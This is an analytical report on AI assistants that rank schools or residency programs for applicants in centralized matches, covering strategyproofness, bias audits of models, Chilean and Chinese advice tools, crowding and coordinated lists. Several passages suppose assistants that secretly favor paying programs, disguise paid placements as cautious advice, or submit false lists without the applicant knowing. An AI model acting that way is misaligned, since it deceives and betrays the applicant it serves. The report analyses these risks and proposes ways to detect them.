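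Many people already try to steer software that learns their tastes. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. The researchers told some that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said that in everyday life they change their behavior to influence recommendations. Some said they ignore content they enjoy so that a platform won't show them too much of it.

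The experiment shows that people try to influence algorithms, but not that they do it well. Within-range regret measures the gain from the best possible lie, and a poorly chosen lie can leave an applicant worse off than honesty would. Suppose a student values X at 10 points, Y at 7 and Z at 6, is sure of getting into Y and Z, and has a 20 percent chance at X. The cautious assistant accepts values from 0 to 10, so the student cannot overstate the value of X.

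| What the student reports for X, Y and Z | List submitted | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 6 (the truth) | Y, X, Z | 7.0 |
| 10, 5, 6 | X, Z, Y | 6.8 |
| 10, 5, 4 | X, Y, Z | 7.6 |

Lowering only Y puts X first but also moves Z above Y, so the student gains nothing unless they lower Z too. With twelve programs and a rule the assistant does not disclose, finding the right set of false values could take many attempts. Applicants who describe their tastes in words may have even less control. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, people conveyed their preferences to a model less accurately through written instructions than through their choices.

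Seeing a draft makes the search much easier under DA because the student can keep changing the description until the draft matches their true ranking, without knowing anything about other applicants. If the assistant lets the student edit the draft, moving X to the top is simpler than changing the description and doesn't risk disturbing the rest of the list.

A draft helps less under immediate acceptance. Ben can see that a copying assistant has put X first, but he can't tell this is a mistake unless he knows that X will reject him and that Y will fill in the first round. Participants in Featherstone and Niederle's laboratory experiment generally failed to find the best list under this rule. Applicants who misled an assistant would also have to guess how it would respond.

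## What happens if the assistant favors some programs over others?

An assistant that understands an applicant perfectly can still submit a list that serves someone else. Suppose a company earns a fee whenever one of its users gets a place at Y. Its assistant adds a bonus b to the value the applicant puts on Y, then looks for the list with the highest total. Deferred acceptance (DA) without a cap is strategyproof for whoever controls the list, which here is the company. The assistant's best list therefore ranks the programs by those totals, just as an applicant's best list is the true ranking.

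Ana values X at 10 points and Y at 7, and could get into either. The assistant puts Y first once b exceeds 3. Ana then gets Y and loses 3 points, and Ben moves up to X, just as with the cautious assistant. Y benefits too, because it ranks Ana above Ben. A hospital in Y's position would have a reason to pay for this. A school that admits by lottery would care less about which student it got, but it might pay for help filling its seats.

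An applicant can lose at most b points because of the bonus, provided the other lists stay the same. The places an applicant can get don't depend on their own list, so the assistant gives up a better place for Y only if the bonus makes up the difference. With a bonus of 1 point, Ana would still get X. A bonus this small would affect only applicants who could get into both Y and a program they like slightly more. If there were many such applicants, Y could gain a lot of them without any one of them losing much.

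The people running the match could not detect the bonus, just as they could not detect an honest mistake, and the assignment is stable according to the lists they received. If Ana knew about the bonus, she could cancel it by understating Y's value, so this is another case of within-range regret.

Other rules make bias easier to hide. Under immediate acceptance, listing a less popular school first can be good advice, so an assistant could present a paid placement as cautious advice. When a match limits the length of lists, the assistant could drop X and say that Ana needed the space for a safer choice. Bias could also enter before the ranking begins. A family that asks an assistant to narrow New York's 700 programs to twelve will probably never notice that a suitable one is missing.

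### Where a bias could come from

Advertising already helps pay for some AI assistants. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that OpenAI launched ads in February 2026 and let users avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google also uses the text of an AI-generated answer, along with the query, to decide which ads to show. An ad beside an answer doesn't change anyone's list. But a private school might pay to reach a family that asks for help with its list, because the family reveals where it lives, what the child is like and which schools it is considering.

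The assistant's maker may also have other interests. Shahidi and colleagues expect the results of using AI agents to depend partly on whether an agent works within one platform or across several. An assistant built into a school-search website might favor the programs that pay to appear there. Even if an assistant's maker takes no money from schools, ads could reach the assistant through the tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply ads to AI agents this way.

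Models can also favor some programs without anyone paying for it, because of what they learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that only partly resemble ranking programs.

### More expensive options for richer users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether personal agents change their recommendations when they can tell how wealthy a user is. They ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and PhD programs in computer science. In each trial, the agent recommended five options from a fixed catalog of 200. The 32 invented users made identical requests, but their profiles and emails differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood.

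Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where the data were reliable. For PhD programs, the researchers compared the net cost per year, which ranged from the student paying $61,000 to the student receiving $20,000.

| Model | Extra yearly cost of PhD programs recommended to wealthier users |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $1,061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2,406 |
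| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,467 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −$2,056 |

Wealthier users tended to get higher-ranked programs, and poorer users fully funded ones. A poorer student may well prefer a funded place, so this gap alone does not show that the agents served anyone badly. The flight results are clearer because some users asked for the cheapest flight. For those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

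Hiding a user's financial details removed most of the gap, but hiding other details often did not. When users' employment was hidden from GPT-5.5, its gap for insurance grew by 40 percent. A family that doesn't mention its income to the assistant may therefore still reveal it if the assistant can read its email.

Choosing five PhD programs from 200 is similar to drawing up a shortlist of schools. It is much less like copying a ranking the applicant has already approved, since such a ranking is at least as precise an instruction as a price limit. But if some models depart from a request for the cheapest flight, a request for "the best schools for my daughter" leaves far more room for assumptions about money. Public schools charge no tuition, so any such steering would affect the prestige or location of the listed schools, not their price.

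### What shopping agents respond to

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

All three models favored the top row. The researchers estimated that moving a product there from the bottom row multiplied the odds that a model would choose it over a given rival by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling a model to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Position also had a strong effect when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

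A "Sponsored" label made the models less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" label made them more likely to. Sellers could also influence the models by changing product descriptions. When another AI system rewrote a description, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, although the increase was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

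School directories also list programs in some order and describe them, so a program might gain by rewriting its entry so that models pick it more often, without paying the assistant's maker. But the shoppers in this experiment had stated no requirements, and an applicant's stated tastes should leave less room for such effects. The models tested are also more than a year old. Their tendency to avoid sponsored products is only mildly reassuring, because a company that sells placements could hide the label from its model or instruct the model to favor sponsors.

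### Prestige, place and family background

Audits of educational advice are closer to the task of choosing programs. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programs where each of 360 invented students would have a good chance of acceptance. The students differed in gender, nationality and economic class. Between 52 and 80 percent of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain.

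The researchers scored each university's prestige from 0 to 1, based on a world ranking. Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students with a "high-class" financial background and 0.57 for those with a "low-class" one. The gap was smaller for Llama (0.90 and 0.79) and Gemma (0.65 and 0.55). Cost could justify some of these gaps, since the prompt mentioned money. The models also often recommended social policy programs to women and transgender students who had described a strong engineering background, which is harder to justify.

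Language models also seem to recommend famous universities disproportionately often. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gupta and Ranjan in which top-ranked institutions made up 72 percent of models' suggestions but less than 9 percent of real enrollment. Many students would like to attend a top university, so this comparison does not show that the suggestions went against their wishes.

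Newer models also respond to a student's background. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, by having them answer multiple-choice questions as a school counselor. Each case appeared once with each of 14 labels, such as "low-income", and once with no label. The college counseling questions used four-point scales for the student's potential, likely career and best next step.

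When the models were given no other information about a student, they rated low-income students 0.42 points lower than unlabeled ones and affluent students 0.47 points higher. Some differences were the opposite of familiar human prejudices. For example, the models rated African American girls 0.37 points higher than unlabeled students. Across all groups, the average difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

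These models were judging students rather than ranking schools, and they could answer only with a single letter. But an assistant that expects less of a low-income student might needlessly leave demanding programs off the list. Detailed information about the student should reduce this risk, although the experiment with personal agents shows that financial details can themselves create bias.

### Tests with assigned preferences

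Because nobody can look up Ana's true ranking, a tester can check the assistant for bias by inventing an applicant and deciding what that applicant wants. Suppose the tester sets the value of program X at 10 points and gradually raises the value of program Y. An unbiased assistant moves Y above X when Y passes 10. If the assistant moves Y up when Y passes 7, it is giving Y a bonus of 3 points.

The tester would need to reverse the order of the schools to make sure the assistant isn't favoring whichever comes first. Swapping the schools' names while keeping the facts the same would show whether the name itself affects the ranking. New York's 700 programs form about 245,000 pairs, so a tester would have to start with the most likely sources of bias, such as programs that advertise with the assistant's maker.

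An assistant could pass this test and still be biased when it has to infer an applicant's tastes, so testers should also use short, vague descriptions and check whether the list changes when they alter only the family's background. They would need to repeat the tests after every update. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row after one update.

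### Confirmation and disclosure

Asking applicants to confirm the final list protects them only if they read it carefully. Ana can easily see that Y is above X, but she can't see a program that the assistant never mentioned. If the assistant's descriptions have already changed her tastes, she will sincerely confirm the list.

Login rules make it harder for an assistant to certify a list without the applicant. NMS's *Account User Guide for Applicants* says that applicants in the 2027 match for podiatric residencies need their password to certify a list. The NRMP is adding a second form of verification to protect rank lists and other data from unauthorized access, according to its *June 2026 Illuminator Newsletter* (2026). Neither measure can stop an applicant from approving a biased list or giving an assistant everything it needs to log in.

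Applicants can also make bias harder to hide by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for one defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table comparing travel time, courses and admission chances would help Ana judge X and Y for herself, though less so if the assistant had also chosen which schools to include.

Companies could tell applicants which programs pay them. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which labeling a product as an ad made users trust the AI less, even though they had asked for that kind of product. Users may be right to trust it less, but this gives companies a reason not to disclose payments. Showing Ana her list with and without the bonus would tell her whether the payment had changed it, which a general notice would not do. A company could not make this comparison for a learned bias that it had not discovered.

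### Persuasion and confidentiality in the residency match

The residency match's rules against pressuring applicants apply mainly to programs. Under NRMP's applicant agreement for 2026, programs may not ask applicants where else they have interviewed or how they plan to rank programs. They also may not suggest that applicants must promise to rank a program to get a place on its list. Both sides may express interest voluntarily.

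The agreement gives applicants a general right to be "free of persuasion", but its list of forbidden acts does not mention paying an AI company for a better position. Programs sign a separate agreement, and NRMP might treat such a payment as a breach of the duty to behave ethically. The company that makes the assistant, however, need not have signed anything with NRMP.

NRMP is also testing a way to reduce pressure after interviews. Calli and Gaabucayan describe a pilot in which programs in internal medicine, pediatrics and vascular surgery can choose to lock their certified lists early. A locked list cannot change, so an applicant gains nothing by promising to rank that program first. The lock does not stop an assistant from influencing the applicant's own list.

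Confidentiality rules keep applicants' rank lists from programs, and NRMP's *U.S. Senior Welcome Newsletter* (2026) tells applicants not to ask how programs plan to rank them. But an assistant's maker could learn thousands of applicants' rankings before the deadline. If it sold that information, programs could use it to decide whom to rank or which posts to withhold from the match. Applicants have a right to keep their rankings private, but the agreement does not say what a company must do with rankings that applicants have shared with it.

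The clause on AI has a different purpose. NRMP's *Medical School and Applicant Match Participation Agreements Available* (2025) attributes it to the rapid spread of AI in the transition to residency. NRMP's *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the organization wants to protect its data from security risks, misinterpretation and biased results, and that it has no specific policy on how participants use AI in applications and interviews. The clause may keep NRMP's data out of a biased assistant, but it would also require an outside auditor to get consent before using AI tools and those data to test an assistant.

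### Trusting the match operator

Applicants also have to trust that the operator follows its own rule. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) describes several cases in which operators did not. In 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the school lottery. In 2020, a new system in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated the distance to schools and assigned nearly 450 students incorrectly.

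Sirguiado and Xie call a rule credible if the operator can never favor someone without risking detection. More precisely, the operator must have no "safe deviation", which is a changed assignment that helps at least one student and that every student could explain by some combination of other people's lists.

Suppose Ana wants Z most, while Ben and Cal both rank X first and Y second. All three schools rank Ana first, Ben second and Cal third. DA gives X to Ben and Y to Cal. If the operator secretly swaps their schools and each student sees only their own result, Ben will assume Ana took X. If the operator publishes the whole assignment, Ben will see that Cal got X despite having lower priority, which could not happen under DA.

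When priorities are strict and publicly known, publishing the full assignment makes deferred acceptance (DA) credible. This isn't true of any other stable rule, or of immediate acceptance, top trading cycles or efficiency-adjusted DA. But if students see only their own results, which Sirguiado and Xie consider closer to normal practice, top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted DA are more credible than DA. Unlike those two rules, DA sometimes leaves two students wanting to swap places, and an operator can make the swap without anyone else noticing.

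Lotteries weaken the case for publishing assignments. If students know only their own lottery positions, Ben can't tell whether Cal had lower priority at X, so DA is not credible even when everyone sees the full assignment. An operator would also have to reveal enough about the lottery for students to check the results.

An outsider could not use any of these checks to detect that an assistant had changed Ana's list, because the operator would have applied the rule correctly to the list it received. But Ana could. In the original example, if her assistant puts Y first, she will see that Ben was assigned to X, a school she prefers to her own and where she has higher priority than he does. Either the operator broke its rule or her submitted list was not her true ranking, and she can find out which by looking at the list. Publishing the lowest priority among the students each school admitted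 would let her make the same check without revealing where Ben went.

Residency applicants can't do this, because programs' rankings are confidential. The NRMP's agreement also offers no warranty that the system will process certified lists properly. This is a legal disclaimer, not evidence of errors, but it leaves applicants responsible for checking their own lists, the only part of the process they can see.

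## What happens when many applicants rely on the same software?

In a large match, one applicant's list hardly affects anyone else's chances, so an assistant with a single user can treat the other lists as fixed. When an assistant has a million users, its advice helps determine those lists, and advice that would help any one user may fail when everyone follows it. The best field evidence comes from Chile, where automated forecasts have reached hundreds of thousands of applicants since 2017. Those forecasts came from simulations of the match, not language models.

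### Warnings about going unplaced

Chile assigns school places through deferred acceptance. Families can safely rank schools in their true order of preference, but they first have to find schools to rank, and many stop looking too soon. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 survey that 48,929 applicants completed. The most common reason for not adding more schools, at 35 percent, was that the family expected to get a place at one already on its list. Among applicants with any real risk of going unplaced, families put their chance of a place at 76 percent on average, when the true average was 44 percent.

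The application website warned every applicant whose predicted risk of going unplaced was at least 30 percent. A nonprofit made the predictions by drawing simulated applicants from the previous year's lists and, after the first few days, from lists that families had already submitted that year. It gave them lottery numbers, ran the match 500 times and counted how often applicants with each kind of priority missed out on a place.

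Arteaga and colleagues compared about 41,000 applicants just above and just below the 30 percent line, who were otherwise very similar. The warning led 21.6 percent of applicants to add at least one school. These applicants added 1.6 on average and cut their risk of going unplaced by 15.5 percentage points, or 58 percent. They also enrolled in schools that did more to raise test scores. Most put the new schools at the end of their lists, and the warning led only about 1 percent of applicants to reorder the schools they had already listed, so it probably caused little misreporting.

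Other applicants lost less than these gains might suggest. About 57 percent of the reduction in risk came from schools with spare seats, where a new student displaces no one. The rest came from schools that filled up, where some of the seats would probably have gone to someone else.

The personal forecast seems to have been important. In 2016, messages that encouraged longer lists without mentioning the applicant's own risk had no clear effect. In 2021, a warning about the average risk worked about half as well as a personal one. The Chilean system also required many applicants to list at least two schools, and students who added a second school only because of this rule were 10 percentage points less likely to enroll there if they got a place. An assistant that pads a list with unfamiliar schools could cause similar refusals.

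New Haven, which had by then switched to DA with a limit on list length, tried the same approach in 2020. The district emailed 740 applicants whose predicted risk was above 50 percent, with a link to a simulator where they could try out other lists. Among applicants near the 50 percent cutoff, the email led 13.8 percent to lengthen their lists, and those who did reduced their risk by 42 percent. The sample was small, but the result resembles Chile's.

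### Trials with Chilean college applicants

In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed advice on applicants to Chile's most selective universities. These students rank up to ten programs, and test scores and school grades determine their priority under a version of deferred acceptance (DA). In the 2022 admissions round, the education ministry emailed personal website links to 107,663 students who had applied in the first half of the application period. About 29 percent opened them.

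The researchers randomly varied what the websites showed. The most detailed advice on admission chances gave each listed program's past cutoffs (the scores of the last students admitted) and flagged programs where the student had less than a 1 percent chance. It also told students at risk of going unplaced to add safer choices, and suggested that students who were almost certain to get their first choice consider more ambitious programs.

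The ministry extended the advice to all early applicants in 2023. To measure its effect, the researchers sent a random group of students WhatsApp messages urging them to open their websites.

| Result | 2022 trial: rate without the advice | 2022 trial: gain | 2023: rate without the message | 2023: gain from opening the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a place, although the first list would have brought none | 2.8 percent | 1.2 points | 6.0 percent | 3.5 points |
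| Got a program ranked higher than the one the first list would have brought | 3.3 percent | 0.6 points | 6.8 percent | 3.6 points |

The trial's gains were relative increases of 44 and 20 percent from very low starting rates. Neither was significant at the 5 percent level after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The share of students who both got a better result and were still in the same program two years later rose from 2.1 to 2.8 percent, which was significant by the same standard.

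To look for harm to other students, Larroucau and colleagues reran the 2022 assignment as if the students who received information about their chances had kept their original lists. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the comparison group had done worse because those students changed their lists, as had 206 later applicants, also about 0.5 percent. Twenty percent of the 147,056 seats stayed empty. Students' tastes also varied widely, and those who benefited went to 910 different programs, with the typical program gaining one student.

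Advising more people would have reduced the benefit. The researchers simulated a market in which every early applicant received the full advice. The gain for students who would have gone unplaced was 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 in the trial, and the gain for those who could improve on their first result was 0.4 points, compared with 0.6. The simulation reused a limited set of real lists, which probably made students' choices look more alike than they would be, so it may overstate how much students would compete for the same places.

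The larger gains in 2023 are inconclusive. They were measured by comparing students in the same market who did and did not open their websites, so they include any seats that one group took from the other. The students who responded to the messages also differed from those in the trial, and the advice had changed.

### AI tools for China's university applications

Far more applicants use AI in China. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 college entrance exam, the gaokao. Many provinces then use the parallel mechanism, which finalizes places after each band of choices.

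*AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) describes free tools from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Ministry of Education relaunched its own free service in June 2026, with recommendations for 31 provincial-level regions. Users typically enter their score, provincial rank, exam subjects and preferences, and the tools suggest universities and majors. Some tools group their suggestions into ambitious, realistic and safe choices.

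These tools can widen a family's search, much as the Chilean warnings did. In *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026), a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou says his family knew only about universities near home until chatbots showed them universities across the country that his son's score could get him into.

Usage is clearly high, but the published figures are hard to interpret. *让AI帮填高考志愿火了！专家提醒：容易掉坑* (2026), a report by the news service Nanfang Plus (南方+), gives several of the companies' own usage counts, and Zhang cites a forecast by the research firm iiMedia.

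| Figure for 2026 | Number | Number per exam candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Baidu's gaokao services | About 250 million | 19 |
| Users of AI application tools, as forecast by iiMedia | More than 92 million | 7 |
| People asking Alibaba's Qwen about the gaokao | 14 million | 1.1 |

Parents, relatives and younger students presumably account for much of this, and Baidu's count covers all its gaokao services. Xinhua also cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025. According to iiMedia, 78.4 percent of candidates have used AI to search for universities or draft a plan, but Zhang does not report how many people iiMedia surveyed. None of these figures measures how many students submitted the choices a tool recommended.

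The quality of the advice varies widely. For *很多人“AI一键生成高考志愿”，专家紧急提醒* (2026), reporters at Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) tested several apps by posing as a Guangdong student with 640 points who wanted to study computing. One app suggested Peking University as an ambitious choice and gave the student a 41 percent chance of admission. In 2025, a score of 640 ranked 6,295th in the province, while Peking University's cutoff was 689, which ranked 105th. Another app listed a cutoff of 616 for computing at South China University of Technology, but the real cutoff was 635. Several apps hid most of their results until the user bought a membership. These tests don't show how common such errors are, and the reporters mostly tested specialized apps rather than the big companies' assistants.

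In the United States, OpenAI added a college planner to ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026. It helps students track deadlines, financial aid, scholarships and fee waivers, according to *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens* (Revell, 2026). Most American colleges admit students separately, so the planner helps with paperwork rather than with a ranked list for a match.

### Crowding

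The main worry about the Chinese tools is that they steer too many applicants to the same programs. In 中国之声's national radio broadcast *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026), Xu Qicheng, a teacher in Anhui province who has advised applicants for years, says that most people use the same few tools, which give nearly identical advice to students with the same scores. Xu says these students then choose the same programs, and more of them miss every program on their lists, but gives no data. A parent in the same broadcast bought several tools and received a different plan from each, so crowding may be worse among users of one tool than across the whole market.

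Alibaba's product manager told Nanfang Plus that two students with the same score, subjects and province get entirely different answers if their preferences differ. This would reduce crowding, but only if students tell the tool enough about themselves. Two students who enter only the same score and "computer science" would probably get similar answers.

Crowding does the most harm when lists are short. Suppose 100 students with similar scores apply to ten programs with ten seats each, and each student may list three. If an assistant recommends the same three programs to everyone, 30 students get places, 70 get none and 70 seats stay empty. If it recommends each program as a first choice to ten students, everyone gets in. Lists in China now often include dozens of choices. This protects applicants much better than a list of three, unless a tool fills all the entries from the same small group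 of colleges.

Suppose 100 students compete for two programs with 50 seats each, in a match that uses deferred acceptance and a lottery to decide priority. If they all submit full lists, everyone gets a place whatever the assistant recommends, but many could end up in the program they like less. Half the students truly prefer each program, so honest lists would give everyone their first choice. If the assistant persuades all of them to rank the more famous program first, the lottery will on average send 25 students there who would have been happier at the other, and send 25 to the other who would have been happier at the famous one. An assistant that copies students' true rankings doesn't cause these mismatches. Popular programs may still attract too many applicants, but that would happen without the software.

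The kind of information also matters. The Chilean advice told students about their own chances, which led them to make different choices. Larroucau and colleagues contrast it with a study in which families learned about school quality, which encourages everyone to want the same schools. Allende, Gallego and Neilson, who conducted that study, estimated that limited seats would greatly reduce the benefits of a citywide program. AI assistants that favor prestigious universities, as several models did in earlier tests, could also steer applicants toward the same schools, without giving families any new facts.

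In *扎堆用AI填志愿或致报考撞车AI填报志愿五条实用建议* (2026), the newspaper 三湘都市报 advises Chinese families to check several tools against each other and watch for similar algorithms. This should catch some factual errors, but it will do less to reduce crowding if the tools use the same data and all favor famous schools.

AI agents can also cause congestion by making it easy to contact people. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulates an open market in which customers' agents send messages to service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 to 2 percent, and the net benefit fell by 88 percent. A match avoids this problem because its algorithm can process extra entries on a list with almost no extra computation. However, residency applicants must get interviews before the match, and assistants that made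 it effortless to apply everywhere could flood programs with applications at that stage.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Even an accurate record of last year's cutoffs can mislead applicants if too many of them act on it. Suppose 200 students, ranked by exam score, all prefer Cedar College, which has 50 seats, to Maple College, which has 150. Each student can list only one. Last year, 30 of the top 80 students listed Maple to be safe, so Cedar's last seat went to the student ranked 80th.

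This year, an assistant tells everyone about that cutoff. All of the top 80 list Cedar, which has room for only 50. The students ranked 51st to 80th end up with no place, while 30 seats at Maple stay empty. The student ranked 70th would have got into Cedar if no one else had seen the forecast and everyone else had behaved as they did last year, but the forecast failed because so many people believed it.

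A more cautious assistant could make the opposite mistake. Suppose a year later it recommends Cedar only to students ranked at least ten places above the latest cutoff, which is now 50th. Only 40 students apply, and ten seats stay empty. Cedar would have taken anyone that year, and that record may lead far too many students to apply the next year.

An assistant can avoid this by predicting how its users will respond to its forecast. A forecast cutoff rank is correct if it matches the cutoff that results once everyone has acted on it. In the example, a forecast of 80th produces a cutoff of 50th, so it is wrong. If every student at or above the forecast rank lists Cedar and everyone else lists Maple, a forecast of 50th produces a cutoff of 50th and fills every seat. To find the correct forecast in a real market, the assistant would have to know how many applicants use it, how many follow its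 advice and what rival assistants are recommending.

Under DA without a cap, the problem disappears if everyone ranks truthfully, because the forecast changes no one's list and so cannot change the cutoff. This is another reason for an assistant not to reorder a DA list by admission chances. Forecasts can still affect which schools families look for, as they did in Chile, and a tool that recommended the same undersubscribed school to everyone at risk could quickly fill it.

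The Chilean forecasts partly accounted for changes in demand because they used lists from the current year. They were slightly too optimistic about the riskiest applications, but much more accurate than families' own beliefs. Families with almost no chance of a place thought, on average, their chance was nearly 70 percent.

For the 2023 college round, a new scoring scale made past cutoffs useless, so the websites showed provisional cutoffs based on the applications already in. These were probably too low for programs that later applicants also wanted, unless enough early applicants switched to other programs. The researchers had wanted to show forecast ranges for the final cutoffs, but the ministry dropped this to secure support for the policy. Larroucau and colleagues compare the system to one round of a match that repeatedly publishes provisional cutoffs and lets applicants revise their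 lists. With more rounds, the forecasts could account for how students reacted to earlier forecasts.

Xu points out that historical data in China lag behind changes in the number of seats and the popularity of majors. A shared tool can also spread simple errors. A family that misremembers a cutoff may lead one student to choose the wrong college, but an app that lists a cutoff 19 points too low can mislead every user with a score in that range, and they will all be competing for the same seats.

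### One provider submitting many lists

A company that writes lists for many applicants could choose those lists together. In the earlier example with one-seat schools A, B and C, student 1 ranks the schools B, A, C, while students 2 and 3 rank them A, B, C. School A ranks the students 1, 3, 2, and school B ranks them 2, 1, 3.

| Student | Place under DA with true lists | Place if student 3 lists C first |
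|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, the second choice | B, the first choice |
| 2 | B, the second choice | A, the first choice |
| 3 | C, the third choice | C, the third choice |

When student 3 lists C first, the three students apply to different schools and all keep their places. The efficiency-adjusted rule produces the same assignment, but only if student 3 agrees to waive a priority. A shared assistant could produce this assignment under ordinary DA without the district knowing. If the assistant submitted the list itself, it could do so without student 3 knowing either.

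Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that when applicants propose, no group can submit false lists that get every member a better place than if all had been truthful, so at least one applicant who misreports must gain nothing. In the example, students 1 and 2 cannot arrange the swap by themselves. As long as student 3 truthfully applies to A first, A will hold either student 3 or student 1, and it ranks both above student 2. The swap works only if student 3 changes their list, and student 3 gets C either way.

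The theorem applies to places in a single match with known priorities, so a provider could get around it. Students 1 and 2 could pay student 3, or the provider could sign up families before anyone knows which position they will be in. Suppose a first choice is worth 10 points, a second choice 6 and a third choice nothing. A family equally likely to be in any of the three positions would average 4 points with true lists and about 6.7 with coordinated ones, so it would have a reason to join.

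The false list is harmless to student 3 only if the provider has predicted the other lists correctly. If student 1 leaves for a private school at the last minute, student 3 would get a place at A with the true list but still gets C with the false one. If the chance of this is 5 percent and A is worth 10 points to student 3, student 3 loses half a point on average by submitting the false list and gains nothing. An assistant that submits it is not loyal to student 3. The mistake could also hurt someone outside the group who would otherwise have got the seat at C.

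If the prediction is right, this kind of coordination cannot hurt an outsider. Student 3 has only moved a school they would have got anyway to the top of their list, so the original assignment is still stable under the new lists. DA gives every applicant at least as good a place as any stable assignment would.

Applicants who don't use an assistant can lose when its provider moves one of its users to a different school. Suppose Sam and Tess use the same assistant and Uma does not. Three schools, Dale, Cove and Glen, have one seat each. Sam values Dale at 10 points and Cove at 9. Tess values Dale at 10 and the other two at 0. Uma wants Cove most. Dale ranks Sam first, then Tess, then Uma, and Cove ranks Sam first, then Uma, then Tess.

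With true lists, Sam gets Dale, Uma gets Cove and Tess gets Glen. If the assistant puts Cove first on Sam's list, Sam gets Cove, Tess gets Dale and Uma gets Glen. The combined value for Sam and Tess, the assistant's two users, rises from 10 points to 19. But Sam loses a point, and Uma loses her favorite school to Sam, who preferred Dale. A company that tried to maximize its users' average satisfaction would choose this outcome, and so might one that charged Tess more than Sam. The district would see nothing unusual, but Sam could prevent it by checking the list.

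Assistants could also cause a mild form of unplanned coordination. If an assistant tells student 3 that A is out of reach, student 3 may leave it off the list, as many applicants already do with schools they think will reject them. If B is out of reach too and student 3 drops both, students 1 and 2 get their first choices. Accurate forecasts could remove many pointless applications and make the assignment more efficient, but any errors would hurt the applicants who drop schools.

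Under immediate acceptance, coordination can help everyone in the group. In the earlier example, the doctors Eli and Fay both got their second choice because each assistant played safe. A single provider serving both doctors could put each one's first choice at the top of their list, and both would get it.

The provider could also prevent crowding by giving different advice to similar students, as in the example with ten programs. But if two students have the same score and tastes, and the college they both prefer has room for only one of them, the provider has to decide which one to send there. It could draw lots, or it could favor the one who paid for a premium membership.
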